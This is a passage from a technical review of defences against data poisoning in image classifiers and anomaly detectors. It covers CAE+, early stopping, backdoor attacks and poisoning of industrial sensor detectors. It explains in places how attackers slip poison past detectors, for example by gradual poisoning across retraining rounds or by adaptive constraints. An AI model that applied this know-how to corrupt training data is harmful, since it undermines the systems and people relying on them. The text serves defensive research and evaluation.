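
| Defence and measure | Poison in the base set | Clean base set | Impure base set | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: poison caught | 1 in 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% by guessing |
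| MNTD: area under the curve | 10 in 1,000 | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% by guessing |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success rate | 30 in 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% with no defence |
| I-BAU: attack success rate | 8 in 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% with no defence |
| MW-Net: accuracy | 20 in 100 | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% with no defence |

(The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen model with a backdoor looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.)

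A single poisoned image took the frequency detector from nearly perfect to far worse than guessing, and I-BAU was almost as fragile. Both I-BAU and Neural Cleanse add a trigger to some images in the base set and retrain the model to ignore it, but I-BAU uses fewer of these images. Zeng and colleagues think stray poisoned images, which train the model to respond to a trigger, can therefore outweigh them more easily.

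MW-Net performed much better with an impure base set. In that set, 20% of the labels were wrong, the same share as in the suspect data, so a defender who picked a base set at random from that data could expect about the same impurity. MW-Net still beat having no defence by 12 percentage points. How pure the base set must be clearly depends on the defence, but each defence was tested on only one dataset and one standard attack.

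The figures show that a base set can make the outcome worse if the defender wrongly trusts it. None of the five is an autoencoder, so the figures don't measure what one poisoned image would do to CAE.

### Can people or software pick out a clean base set?

The human reviewers in the study by Zeng and colleagues missed about 11% of the poison in which both the image and the label were wrong. They also wrongly rejected about 9% of the clean images. Each set they reviewed held 900 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, so roughly 818 clean and 11 poisoned images would pass, and the resulting base set would be about 1.3% poison. A single poisoned image was enough to disable the frequency detector, and if the defender drew 100 images at random from this base set, the chance of getting at least one poisoned image would be around 73%.

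Review does little against attacks that alter only the image. About 86 of the 100 poisoned images would pass, and the accepted set would be about 9.5% poison, down from 10% before review.

Software could instead rank the images and keep the least suspicious. Zeng and colleagues tried five such methods, each selecting 100 images per class, and none was reliably precise enough. Against a clean-label backdoor attack called Narcissus, 6% of the images that the best method selected for the attacked class were poisoned, compared with 10% for random selection.

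The worst method trained a model on the whole contaminated dataset, used it to reconstruct a typical image of each class, and kept the images closest to that reconstruction. For the class that Narcissus had attacked, all 100 images it kept were poisoned. The model had probably learned the poison as typical of the class, so the genuine images looked like outliers. This is an extreme case of the circular problem with data-dependent detectors, which led Zeng and colleagues to build Meta-Sift, their own tool for choosing a base set.

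### Autoencoders that proved hard to poison

The strongest contrary evidence comes from industrial control. Factories and water plants use autoencoders to check whether sensor readings are consistent with one another. They retrain the autoencoders regularly because equipment and operating conditions change. An attacker who controls a sensor could therefore feed the autoencoder slightly false readings over several rounds of retraining, until it accepts a reading that would once have raised an alarm.

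Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested this on SWaT, a public dataset from a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore. It has readings from seven days of normal operation and four days during which researchers attacked the plant. In one attack, a sensor falsely reports that a tank is nearly empty, so the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. Ten of the recorded attacks suited the experiment.

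The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, but only readings that raised no alarm could enter the next round of training. Kravchik and Shabtai gave the attacker two ways to choose the poison:

- *Interpolation* starts from acceptable readings and tries to move halfway to the false reading the attacker ultimately wants. If that raises an alarm, it tries a smaller step. If it doesn't, the readings enter the training data and the next step starts from there.
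- *Back-gradient optimisation* works backwards through the training process to calculate how changing the poison would affect the detector's error on the final attack.

Neither method got any of the ten full-size attacks past the detector. When Kravchik and Shabtai scaled the attacks down, four succeeded, although the detector missed one of those even without poison. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of the four, and lowering the detector's cut-off from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped the other. They concluded that detectors of this kind are hard to manipulate, and suggested that this is because physical laws tightly constrain the readings. The networks were also small, which makes it hard to change their response to one pattern without spoiling it for others.

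The title did not hold up for long. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, used the same two methods on the same plant and mostly succeeded. The two papers appeared in the same year, as preprints, and differ mainly in these respects:

| | Kravchik and Shabtai | Kravchik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, as recorded | Seven, simulated by altering normal readings |
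| Signals in the model | Two, or four in some retests | Three or four |
| Cut-off | 0.2, or 0.1 in one retest | 0.2, or 0.1 for three attacks |
| Initial training data | A recent stretch, ten times as long as the attack | All the normal training data |
| Result | No full-size attack succeeded | Interpolation succeeded for all seven with the shortest input sequences, and for six with longer ones |

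Attacks 33 and 36 in the dataset allow a fairly direct comparison. Kravchik and Shabtai had stopped both, even at reduced size, by modelling four signals. Kravchik and colleagues modelled the same four signals, with the same cut-off and short input sequences, and got each attack through with only one or two stretches of poisoned readings. So the extra sensors must have given less protection than they first seemed to.

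The later paper does not explain the reversal. The simulated attacks may have been easier to hide. Kravchik and colleagues switched to simulation because the recordings contain only the false readings, and an attacker would also need the true ones. Attack size alone is a poor explanation, since attack 32 became smaller in the simulation (1.0 instead of about 1.8) but attack 33 became larger (1.0 instead of about 0.6). The two papers may have measured size differently, though. The training procedure also changed. With this many differences, the earlier result is weak evidence that autoencoders resist poisoning in general.

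In both papers, the attack appears to take some effort. In tests on artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues found that the attacker often needed several times as much poison as original training data. Pairing a detector that read short sequences with one that read long ones increased the amount needed. One attack needed 8 or fewer stretches of poison to succeed against either detector alone and 62 to succeed against the pair, when the original training data were only as long as ten such stretches. Lowering the cut-off also helped, and on the SWaT data it could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms.

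A calculation with averages shows why this kind of poisoning is slow. The detector starts with the same 100 clean examples, which have an average of 0, and rejects anything more than 3 from the current average. The attacker adds ten examples at 3, which moves the average to 0.27. The next ten can be at 3.27, which moves the average to 0.52. Reaching an average of about 1 takes 40 poisoned examples, whereas 10 were enough when the attacker could put them all at 11 from the start. Moving the average by 3 takes about 180, nearly twice the number of clean examples. The attacker would need fewer if the defender threw away old data at each retraining.

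The industrial detectors had the advantage of learning first from normal data. Each version then screened new readings before the next version trained on them. A defender who trains CAE on a suspect dataset has no earlier version to screen it, and all the poison is present from the first round of training.

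## How does CAE+ try to learn the clean pattern from poisoned data?

Razmi and Xiong designed CAE+ for defenders who have only suspect data. It trains on the poisoned dataset without cleaning it first, and relies on *early stopping* to avoid learning the poison. If a network learns what most examples have in common before it learns the exceptions, the defender can stop training in between. Researchers usually measure training time in *epochs*, or passes through the whole training set.

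### Why one stopping time does not suit CAE

CAE trains its classifier and autoencoder together, so both have to stop at the same time, although the classifier is ready sooner. Razmi and Xiong note that its single main layer can usually learn to tell classes apart quickly, especially when there are only two. After that, much of the remaining loss comes from examples whose labels do not fit. The mislabelled 7 in the earlier example has a loss of 3.0, as much as 60 correctly labelled examples with a loss of 0.05 each. Further training therefore lowers the total loss mainly by fitting the flipped labels.

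Razmi and Xiong gave the classifier a fairly large layer and stopped its training early to limit how much it memorised wrong labels. A smaller layer would have less room to memorise them, but one with too few units could miss the general patterns.

CAE takes longer to learn reconstruction than classification. If the defender stops training when the classifier is ready, the compressed form z mostly holds information that separates the classes, and CAE may reconstruct both clean and poisoned images poorly. If the defender keeps training to improve the reconstructions, the classifier may learn the wrong labels in the meantime.

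### Two networks with two training times

CAE+ adds a second network, the *reconstruction auto-encoder* (RAE), which is a copy of CAE's encoder and decoder without the classifier. The RAE trains separately to reduce only the reconstruction error. The CAE trains for 100 epochs and the RAE for 300. CAE+ computes its score with the same weighted sum as CAE, but takes the reconstruction error from the RAE.

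The whole procedure is short:

```
D = suspect training data, a = 0.66

CAE = encoder + decoder + classifier
for 100 epochs:
    for each batch of 256 examples (x, y) in D:
        adjust CAE to reduce RE_CAE(x) + L_CAE(x, y)

RAE = encoder + decoder
for 300 epochs:
    for each batch of 256 examples (x, y) in D:
        adjust RAE to reduce RE_RAE(x)

for each example (x, y) in D:
    score = a * normalised RE_RAE(x) + (1 - a) * L_CAE(x, y)
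fit two bell curves to the scores

for each new suspect example:
    score it with the same CAE and RAE
    keep it if its score belongs to the lower curve
```

For greyscale images, both encoders have the two small layers described earlier. The decoders use two similar layers to reverse the process, and a final layer with one filter produces the rebuilt image. For colour photographs, Razmi and Xiong used one layer in the encoder and one in the decoder. The CAE keeps its classifier layer of 128 units and its *dropout*, which randomly switches off some numbers during training.

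After training, CAE+ does not use the images that the CAE's decoder rebuilds. The decoder may still help during training, because it makes z keep more information about the image than predicting the label requires. Razmi and Xiong compared CAE+ with a CAE alone and an RAE alone, but not with an RAE paired with an ordinary classifier, so it is unclear whether the CAE's decoder contributes anything.

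A defender with clean data doesn't need the second network, because there is no poison to overfit. In that case, Razmi and Xiong trained a CAE alone for 300 epochs.

Whether 100 epochs counts as early is also debatable. That is a lot of training for telling a 4 from a 0, and the classifier could have begun to memorise well before the end. Razmi and Xiong give no results for other stopping times on poisoned data, so the protection might come from stopping early, from the dropout, or from both.

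### Do networks learn the common pattern first?

The main evidence comes from research on accidental labelling mistakes. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared how networks learn real data and random noise, using handwritten digits and small photographs. The networks learned simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorised individual examples. Techniques that limit overfitting, such as dropout, could also hinder memorisation without preventing the networks from learning real data.

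Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, followed the process in more detail on photographs with wrong labels. At first, the error on test images fell as the network fitted the correctly labelled examples. Then the network began to fit more of the wrong labels, which raised the test error and disrupted what it had already learned. After that, it could no longer classify more than half of the correctly labelled training images consistently over eight epochs in a row. A detector that trains for too long may therefore give flipped labels a lower loss and some clean examples a higher one.

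A model usually learns the majority pattern first. One of the two reasons given in *EntropyStop* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is that training reduces the average loss, so 90 clean examples together count nine times as much as 10 poisoned ones.

The other reason concerns how the examples combine. Each example has a *gradient*, which gives the change in the network's weights that would lower its own loss fastest. Training averages the gradients over a batch and changes the weights accordingly. For a small step, the fall in the loss of example i is proportional to

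gᵢ · ḡ

where gᵢ is the example's own gradient and ḡ is the average. The product is large when the two point the same way.

Suppose that all the gradients in a batch of 100 examples have length 1, and that the gradients of the 90 clean examples point in the same direction. The other 10 examples have wrong labels, and each of their gradients is at right angles to all the others. A gradient step then lowers the loss by 0.90 units on each clean example, but by only 0.01 on each wrongly labelled one. The network learns the clean examples 90 times faster, although there are only nine times as many of them.

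The mathematics is clearest for networks built only from weighted sums. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes how these networks learn the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs first and memorise noise late. A relationship's strength depends on how many examples share it and how consistently, so whether the poison is scattered matters a great deal.

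### Backdoor triggers can come first

If the 10 poisoned examples in that batch all pointed in the same direction, the loss of each would fall by 0.10 instead of 0.01. The clean data are also less aligned than assumed above. With ten classes, there are nine clean examples per class, and if each class has its own direction, the loss of each clean example falls by only 0.09. A backdoor attack that poisons 10% of the data can therefore supply more examples of one simple rule ("this trigger means dog") than the clean data supply of any one class.

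Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) observed this order in practice in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They poisoned 10% of a ten-class photo dataset with each of nine backdoor attacks and trained a network on each version. For every attack, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones during the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the average loss on the poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. The loss tended to fall faster for more successful attacks, which makes sense because a trigger the network learns easily also makes an effective backdoor.

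The invented losses below show what this would mean for a detector that stops early. They are for a two-class classifier that starts by giving each class a probability of about one half.

| Epoch | Clean | Label flipped at random | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The loss of a flipped example rises at first, as the classifier grows more confident about the true label, then falls as the classifier memorises the wrong one. A defender who stops at epoch 10 gets a wide gap in loss, between 0.15 and 2.0, and can remove the flipped labels easily. But the backdoored examples have the lowest loss, so by this measure they look like the cleanest data. Waiting longer doesn't help, because their loss never rises above that of the clean examples. CAE+ could catch them through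 the RAE's reconstruction error if the trigger were hard to reconstruct, but Razmi and Xiong left backdoors to future work.

Removing the examples with the lowest losses instead is unreliable. Li and colleagues point out that some backdoored examples keep a high loss even when the average loss is near zero, and that certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. After about 20 epochs, many clean examples also have a low loss.

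Networks also don't learn every backdoor before the clean pattern. *DLP* (2024) also reports that networks got poisoned examples right sooner than clean ones, both for *BadNets*, a standard attack that stamps a visible trigger on images and relabels them, and for a clean-label attack. But *BackdoorBench* (2024) found that in some cases the loss on BadNets examples fell more slowly than the loss on clean data, even though the network eventually learned the backdoor well. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) found that the effect of backdoor data on training differs between attacks, and that BadNets can blend into what a network learns better than many attacks that are harder to see.

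A test by Zeng and colleagues shows how unreliable any single rule is. One of the five selection methods they tried, Loss-Scan, assumes that poison has a low loss early on. It trains for five epochs and keeps the 100 examples per class with the *highest* losses as the cleanest. The poison among those 100 therefore gives a rough idea of what a detector that distrusts high losses would catch:

| Attack | Poison in the attacked class | Poison among the 100 highest losses |
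|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 16.7% | 31.0% |
| BadNets | 33.3% | 33.0% |
| Narcissus | 10% | 18.0% |
| Poison Frogs | 10% | 7.6% |

Flipped labels were almost twice as common among high-loss examples as in the class overall, which supports the order that CAE+ relies on. For BadNets, a high loss did not indicate whether an example was poisoned. Poisoned examples from Narcissus, which is also a backdoor attack, tended to have high losses after five epochs, the opposite of the pattern in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*.

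### Can the RAE train for longer without learning the poison?

The RAE trains on the same poisoned data as the CAE, but for three times as long. Razmi and Xiong say that a high-capacity RAE, particularly one with layers that scan small patches, can train this long without overfitting. This is surprising because larger capacity normally makes overfitting easier. But the RAE they built for digits has only about 300 adjustable weights, and its small size probably protects it from overfitting.

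Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, show what can happen in a larger network. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, of which 95% were 0s and 5% were 2s. Its layers of 1,000 units had roughly 3.6 million weights in total. At first, the reconstruction error fell much faster for the 0s. After a few hundred epochs, it fell faster for the 2s, since the 0s had little error left to reduce and the 2s still had a lot. When training converged, after more than 4,000 epochs, the network rebuilt both digits about equally well and was a poor detector.

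The RAE trains for 300 epochs. If epochs are comparable between the two networks, that is about when the anomalies began to catch up, so the RAE may be a case of early stopping. But the comparison is loose, because a network with 300 weights may never reach the later stage.

Beggel and colleagues do not think stopping training early or using a smaller network solves the problem, because either can leave the autoencoder unable to rebuild normal images accurately. This reduces the difference in error that the detector relies on. The RAE's small size has another drawback. It applies the same few filters across the whole image, so it probably learns to rebuild small pieces of pen stroke more than whole digits. It can't memorise hundreds of individual poisoned images, but it would likely rebuild a 0 as well as a 4, whichever it had trained on. Its error would then mostly reveal odd textures, such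 as those an attacker's pixel changes may leave.

A lower contamination rate should help, but how much is unclear. *Searching for New Physics with Deep Autoencoders* (2018) reports that an autoencoder could still detect unusual particle-physics events when its training data included a small share of them, provided it had not seen "too many". Beggel and colleagues found less benefit. Their ordinary autoencoder had a balanced accuracy of 0.69 when 1% of the training images were anomalies and 0.68 when 0.1% (about six images) were. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal images kept, so guessing scores 0.50.

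It also scored 0.69 and 0.68 on digits that were absent from the training data, so learning the particular anomalies is very unlikely to have been the main problem at these low rates. The network could probably reconstruct most digits by the end of training, and cleaner data would not have changed that.

An autoencoder can also learn poison more easily when the poisoned examples are alike. The 2s in this experiment shared a shape, so the network could reduce its error on all of them by learning one more pattern. The linear autoencoder in the previous section likewise absorbed poison more easily when all of it pointed in one direction. The RAE could be vulnerable to a texture shared by all the poison, because a few filters might be enough to learn it. Its small size, which prevents it from memorising separate images, would then offer much less protection.

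### Choosing when to stop without clean data

The usual way to choose when to stop training is to hold out some clean examples, measure the error on them after each epoch, and stop when it begins to rise. A defender with only suspect data can't do this. Razmi and Xiong fixed the number of epochs in advance, using the same 100 and 300 for all three of their image datasets. A defender with different data has no particular reason to expect those numbers to work, since a harder classification task takes longer to learn and a larger network can memorise sooner.

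For the CAE's classifier, one option is *Label Wave*, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose. After each epoch, it counts how many training examples have changed their predicted label since the epoch before:

PCₜ = number of examples whose prediction at epoch t differs from that at epoch t − 1

The count falls while the network is learning the common patterns and rises when it starts to fit wrong labels. Label Wave averages the count over several epochs to smooth it, and stops training at the first minimum. In tests with 10% to 80% wrong labels, the chosen network's test accuracy was always within one percentage point of the best reached during training.

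Those tests used accidental mistakes or random imitations of them, and an attacker might produce a different pattern. Label Wave is also meant to find the moment when the classifier is most accurate, while CAE+ needs the moment when the gap between the losses of clean and poisoned examples is widest. The two moments may be close, but nobody has checked this for CAE+. With only two easily separated digits, so few predictions may change that the count of changes has no clear minimum.

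Toner (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, argues that held-out data can be used to decide when to stop training even if some of their labels are wrong. In many typical settings, stopping when accuracy on these data peaks gives nearly the best result, as long as they come from the same source as the training data. This works because memorising random mistakes in the training set doesn't improve accuracy on held-out examples. But if an attacker has flipped the labels of one recognisable group, such as the barred 7s, the held-out data will contain the same pattern, and learning it will raise the measured accuracy.

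The RAE has no labels to predict, so it needs a different signal. *EntropyStop* uses the shape of the losses. It divides each example's loss by the total, which gives shares uᵢ that add up to 1, and computes the entropy

H = −Σ uᵢ log uᵢ

Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal and falls when a few examples account for much of the total loss. For example, if nine clean examples and one poisoned one all start with a loss of 1, H starts at 2.30. When the clean losses have fallen to 0.1 and the poisoned one only to 0.9, H is 1.79. If the losses later reach 0.05 and 0.1, H rises to 2.27. EntropyStop looks for the point where entropy is lowest and keeps the network as it was then.

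Huang and colleagues tested this with an autoencoder on 47 datasets that contained anomalies. One of their measures was average precision, which is high when the anomalies come near the top of the ranking:

| Network used | Average precision |
|---|---|
| At the end of training | 0.303 |
| Chosen by EntropyStop | 0.364 |
| Best moment, chosen with the true labels | 0.420 |

The method recovered about half of what the autoencoder lost by training to the end. On some large datasets, it stopped training before the first epoch ended. Masakuna and colleagues also look for anomalies early, in the first ten rounds of training. Both suggest that 300 epochs could be far too many for some networks and datasets. But the entropy tracked detection quality closely on only a little more than half of the 47 datasets. It can be misleading when many normal examples have larger losses than the anomalies.

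A defender could also plant some label flips, as suggested earlier for choosing the weight a, and stop training the CAE when the losses on those examples stand out most. Like Label Wave, this works for scattered wrong labels but gives little warning of a backdoor. The network may have learned the trigger by the second epoch, after which its predictions for the poisoned images will be among the most stable in the dataset.

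## How well did CAE+ work in its tests?

CAE+ did well in the experiments that Razmi and Xiong reported in a 2021 preprint and again at a 2023 conference. Under every attack they tried, a target model trained on the filtered data was almost as accurate as one trained on clean data. But the attacks were not designed to get past the detector, and each test involved only two kinds of image.

### The experiment

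The tests used pairs of classes from three image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes.

| Collection | Classes | Accuracy without poison | Most poison added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 and 0 | 99% | 10% |
| MNIST | 9 and 8 | 95% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Sandal and sneaker | 88% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Top and trouser | 97% | 10% |
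| CIFAR-10 | Airplane and automobile | 73% | 30% |

The target models were *support vector machines* (SVMs), the wide-margin classifiers that Biggio and colleagues attacked. Razmi and Xiong chose SVMs because poisoning damages them more easily than it damages neural networks, so a defence has more damage to repair. The boundary between the classes was linear for the greyscale images and could curve for the photographs.

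The experiment imitates an organisation that retrains its model whenever enough new data have come in, like the one with the weekly spam filter:

1. Draw 60 rounds of 500 images each, and split every round into 100 images for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing.
2. Create poison for each round and add it to the 100 training images.
3. Pool the poisoned training data from 50 rounds, train the detector on the pool, and fit the two bell curves to the scores.
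4. Run the training data from each of the other 10 rounds through the detector, and discard the examples that belong to the higher curve.
5. Train an SVM on what is left of each round, measure its accuracy on that round's test images, and average the 10 results.

At the usual maximum of 10 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the pool holds 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones, so about 9% of the pool is poisoned. If Razmi and Xiong counted the 30% on CIFAR-10 the same way, it would be about 23% of the pool. They consider anything above 10% unrealistic for a real attacker and included the 30% test as a stress test.

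Razmi and Xiong (2021) tested CAE+ against four attacks: label flips, optimal, semi-optimal, and a mixed attack that takes a third of its poison from each of the others. They made the optimal poison with a modified version of SecML, an open-source library for testing the security of machine-learning models. The validation images presumably let the attacker measure the damage while optimising the poison.

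Sixty rounds of 500 images add up to 30,000, but the two CIFAR-10 classes contain only 12,000 images in total and each of the other pairs about 14,000, so some images must appear in more than one round. If the detector had already learned from some of the clean training images in the 10 test rounds, it would probably give them lower scores than new images, making the poison easier to pick out. Razmi and Xiong do not say whether this happened.

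### Accuracy after filtering

Razmi and Xiong compared CAE+ with three alternatives, which learned from the same poisoned data:

- The *centroid detector* scores each example by its distance from the average of its class.
- MagNet is the autoencoder-based defence on which they had modelled CAE.
- MagNet with its reformer also rebuilds every image that passes, and the SVM trains on the rebuilt images.

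All the methods used the mixture model to choose the cut-off, so the comparison mainly measures how well each method scores the examples. MagNet also trained for 300 epochs instead of its original 100. MagNet's second test needs a trusted classifier, and Razmi and Xiong do not explain how they handled this.

The optimal attack did the most damage. With 10% poison, it cut an undefended SVM's accuracy to about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. On the handwritten 4s and 0s, filtering with CAE+ restored accuracy to almost the original 99% under all four attacks, and Razmi and Xiong report that it consistently beat the alternatives. They say the results were similar for sandals and sneakers and for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

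The centroid detector removed many clean images. It still recovered part of the accuracy lost to poisoning, because missed poison can hurt a linear SVM's accuracy much more than losing clean examples does. The centroid detector fell furthest behind CAE+ under the optimal attack.

MagNet failed against label flips, as expected of a method that ignores labels. It did about as well as CAE+ when the attacker had changed the pixels substantially, mostly in the semi-optimal attack. The classifier in CAE+ therefore seems to add little against poison with large pixel changes.

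The reformer improved MagNet's results significantly. It cannot correct a flipped label, so much of the gain probably came from undoing changes to the pixels. CAE+ did better than MagNet even though it has no reformer. Razmi and Xiong suggest adding one but did not try it.

Small differences between the methods, such as a lead of one or two percentage points on CIFAR-10, could be due to chance. Each result is based on 2,000 predictions (10 rounds of 200 test images), so at an accuracy of 73% the standard error is about one percentage point, before counting any variation between the small training sets. The recovery from 60% is far too large to be chance.

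The choice of alternatives also limits what the comparison shows. One is a simple distance measure, and the other two are versions of a defence built for a different problem. Razmi and Xiong mention detectors designed specifically for label flips, which compare each example's label with those of its nearest neighbours, but didn't test one. They also left out methods that retrain the target model to see how each example affects it, which they consider too slow for data that keep arriving. CAE+ may well beat these methods too, but the experiment didn't test it against them.

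### What each network contributes

To find out whether CAE+ needs both of its networks, Razmi and Xiong also tested each one alone on the 4s and 0s, with 10% poison, and compared the F1 scores.

The RAE alone worked against semi-optimal attacks and, less well, against optimal ones. Label flips got past it, because it never uses the labels.

The CAE alone failed against semi-optimal attacks. Razmi and Xiong explain that its score depends more on the classification loss. The formula gives the reconstruction error twice the weight, but that error carries little information because the CAE stops training before it has learned to rebuild images well.

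CAE+ had the best average F1 score across the attacks, but either of its networks alone might match or beat it on the attack that network handles best. A defender who knew that the attacker could change only labels would have little reason to include the RAE, whose reconstruction errors might just add noise to the scores. Using both networks makes sense because defenders rarely know what an attacker can change.

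The comparison doesn't show why the second network helps. The RAE trained for longer than the CAE and didn't share its compressed form with a classifier. Either difference could explain its better reconstruction errors. Razmi and Xiong could have separated the two by testing an RAE that stopped training as early as the CAE.

### Why accuracy recovered when F1 was low

CAE+ had a low F1 score against semi-optimal attacks, but the SVM's accuracy recovered. Most of that poison barely changed during the attacker's search. An image of a 4 that has hardly changed and is still labeled "4" is practically a clean example, but F1 counts it as missed poison.

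If 6 of 10 poisoned examples are like this and the detector removes only the other 4, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.4, so its F1 is only 0.57. The SVM then trains on 100 clean images and 6 poisoned ones that are effectively clean.

Razmi and Xiong added poisoned examples to clean training data and measured how much accuracy the SVM lost. The semi-optimal examples that scored like clean data had little effect. Testing examples individually could miss harm that several cause together. The SVM's accuracy after filtering is better evidence because it reflects everything the detector missed, and that accuracy was almost back to normal.

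Razmi and Xiong report an F1 of almost 1 for the mixed attack, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. About 3 in every 10 examples in that attack are semi-optimal. If most of those are indistinguishable from clean images, the detector should miss about 2 of the 10. Removing the 10 highest scorers would then catch 8 poisoned examples and discard 2 clean ones, for an F1 of 0.8. The semi-optimal examples in the mixture may have changed more than usual, but Razmi and Xiong don't discuss this.

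### Does clean data make a better detector?

Razmi and Xiong also tested how much the contamination affected the detectors. They trained a CAE on clean data for 300 epochs, fitted a centroid detector to clean data, and compared both with the versions trained on poisoned data. All of them filtered training sets with 10% poison, built from the four pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

The clean centroid detector usually did better than the contaminated one. CAE and CAE+ always beat the centroid detector, and by more under the optimal attack.

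The test supports Razmi and Xiong's advice to use CAE alone when clean data are available. It does not isolate how much poison harms CAE+, because the version trained on clean data is a CAE alone, while the version trained on poisoned data also has an RAE. Comparing the same CAE+ after training on clean and on poisoned data would measure the harm better. The test also left out CIFAR-10's photographs, the only images with more than 10% poison.

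### Poison that the detector had not seen before

The detector learned from 50 rounds and then filtered 10 others. This is a sensible way to test a detector meant for new data, but it can hide one of the problems CAE+ was meant to solve.

Suppose the CAE's classifier had memorised all 500 poisoned images in the pool. Each would have a low loss, so a defender who filtered the pool would keep them. A newly flipped 4 in one of the test rounds would still have a high loss, because the classifier had not memorised it. The detector would do well in the test even though it had failed on its own training data.

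The results therefore give some evidence about whether CAE+ learns patterns that many poisoned examples share, but much less about whether stopping early keeps it from memorising individual ones. A defender who has downloaded a single suspect dataset needs to know whether the detector memorises examples, because it has to score the same ones it learned from.

The detector also learned from far more data than the target model, about 5,500 examples compared with about 110 for each SVM. An organisation that retrains weekly would need almost a year to collect 50 rounds of data, and CAE+ could not protect the models trained in the meantime. A classifier trained on a smaller pool would have less from which to learn the clean pattern and could memorise its examples more easily.

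In the instructions for their code, Razmi and Xiong describe training the detectors on different attacks and different amounts of poison. So the detector that faced label flips in the test rounds seems to have learned from data that already contained them. This makes the test harder, because the detector could have absorbed the poison. But the mixture model would also have already fitted its higher curve to the same kind of poison. The experiment doesn't show what happens if the attacker switches to another method in round 51.

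### Why the mixed attack is not adaptive

An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. In these tests, the optimal and semi-optimal attacks looked for the pixels that would do the most damage to an SVM:

maximise the SVM's loss on the validation images after it trains on the poison

An attacker who also wanted to get past CAE+ would add a condition:

keep Error(x) below the cut-off, after CAE+ has learned from the poison

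Without that condition, the attacker has no reason to avoid changes that raise the detector's score, and will make such a change if it does even slightly more damage to the SVM.

The mixed attack does not add the condition either, because it combines poison from three attacks that the attacker prepared without considering the detector. The flipped examples still have a high classification loss, and the strongly altered images still have a high reconstruction error. Razmi and Xiong had also chosen the weight between the two errors to work for all of these attacks.

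Mixing several kinds of poison tests whether one detector can handle them all at once, but it may also make detection easier in one respect. Each kind supplies only about 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones instead of 10, so the networks see any pattern they share less often and are less likely to learn it.

Steinhardt and colleagues chose poison that would pass their filter, and the damage it did shows how much the condition can matter. Razmi and Xiong also cite Koh and colleagues' attack, which uses tightly clustered poison, but they did not test CAE+ against it.

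### Other gaps, and the lack of independent tests

Razmi and Xiong write that their method works for any target model, including neural networks, but they leave testing this to future work. CAE+ doesn't use the target model to score examples, so it would run the same way. The poison would be different, though, because an attacker would optimise it against a neural network, which could make it easier or harder to detect.

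They also leave backdoor attacks to future work, along with problems that have more than two classes. With ten classes, for example, the classifier has more to learn before a wrong label stands out.

The tests also did not include clean-label attacks such as Poison Frogs. The semi-optimal attack keeps the correct label, but its changes don't have to be hard to see. Razmi and Xiong note that autoencoders mostly catch anomalies that differ visibly from real data and are not effective against very small changes.

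No independent test or replication of CAE+ appears to have been published as of October 2026. Razmi Marani's 2023 dissertation includes the method, but it is by the first author and covers the same work. Later papers use related ideas but do not test CAE+. *AutoDetect* trains its own autoencoder on images without anomalies, and *Q-Detection* (2025) warns that a simpler filter, based on reconstruction error alone, may overfit to anomalies. Razmi and Xiong have published their code, with commands for repeating the CIFAR-10 experiments, so other researchers could check those results and try the missing attacks.

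## What other ways are there to build a detector without a guaranteed clean dataset?

CAE+ works without clean data by relying on the order in which networks learn. Other methods rely on a modest sample of trusted examples, agreement between many small models, a clean majority in the data, an autoencoder's behaviour in its first few rounds of training, or a handful of examples that an expert has checked.

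### Enlarging a trusted sample

A neural network detector trained only on a small base set is likely to overfit, so *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) first enlarges the set with artificial examples.

They make these with a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial examples, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. As both improve, the artificial examples come to resemble the real ones. De-Pois uses two such pairs:

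1. Train the first pair on the base set. Both networks also receive the label, so the generator can produce an image for a given class, such as a frog. A third network, the *authenticator*, predicts the label of each artificial example, and its loss feeds into the training of the other two.
2. Add artificial examples to the base set until it is about as large as the suspect dataset.
3. Train the second pair on the enlarged set. Its discriminator is a *critic*, which outputs a number on an open scale instead of a probability. Training pushes the critic's average output up for the enlarged set and down for the second generator's examples.
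4. Discard the second generator and run every suspect example through the critic. A low output counts as suspicious.

The cut-off comes from the critic's outputs on the enlarged set, which roughly follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

cut-off = μ − 1.96σ

On CIFAR-10, μ was −0.573 and σ was 0.211, so De-Pois removed everything that scored below −0.986. About 2.5% of a normal distribution lies below this cut-off, so a defender can expect to lose roughly that share of clean data even without an attack. But the cut-off doesn't depend on the suspect data, so clean data do not get split into two groups, as they can with CAE's mixture model.

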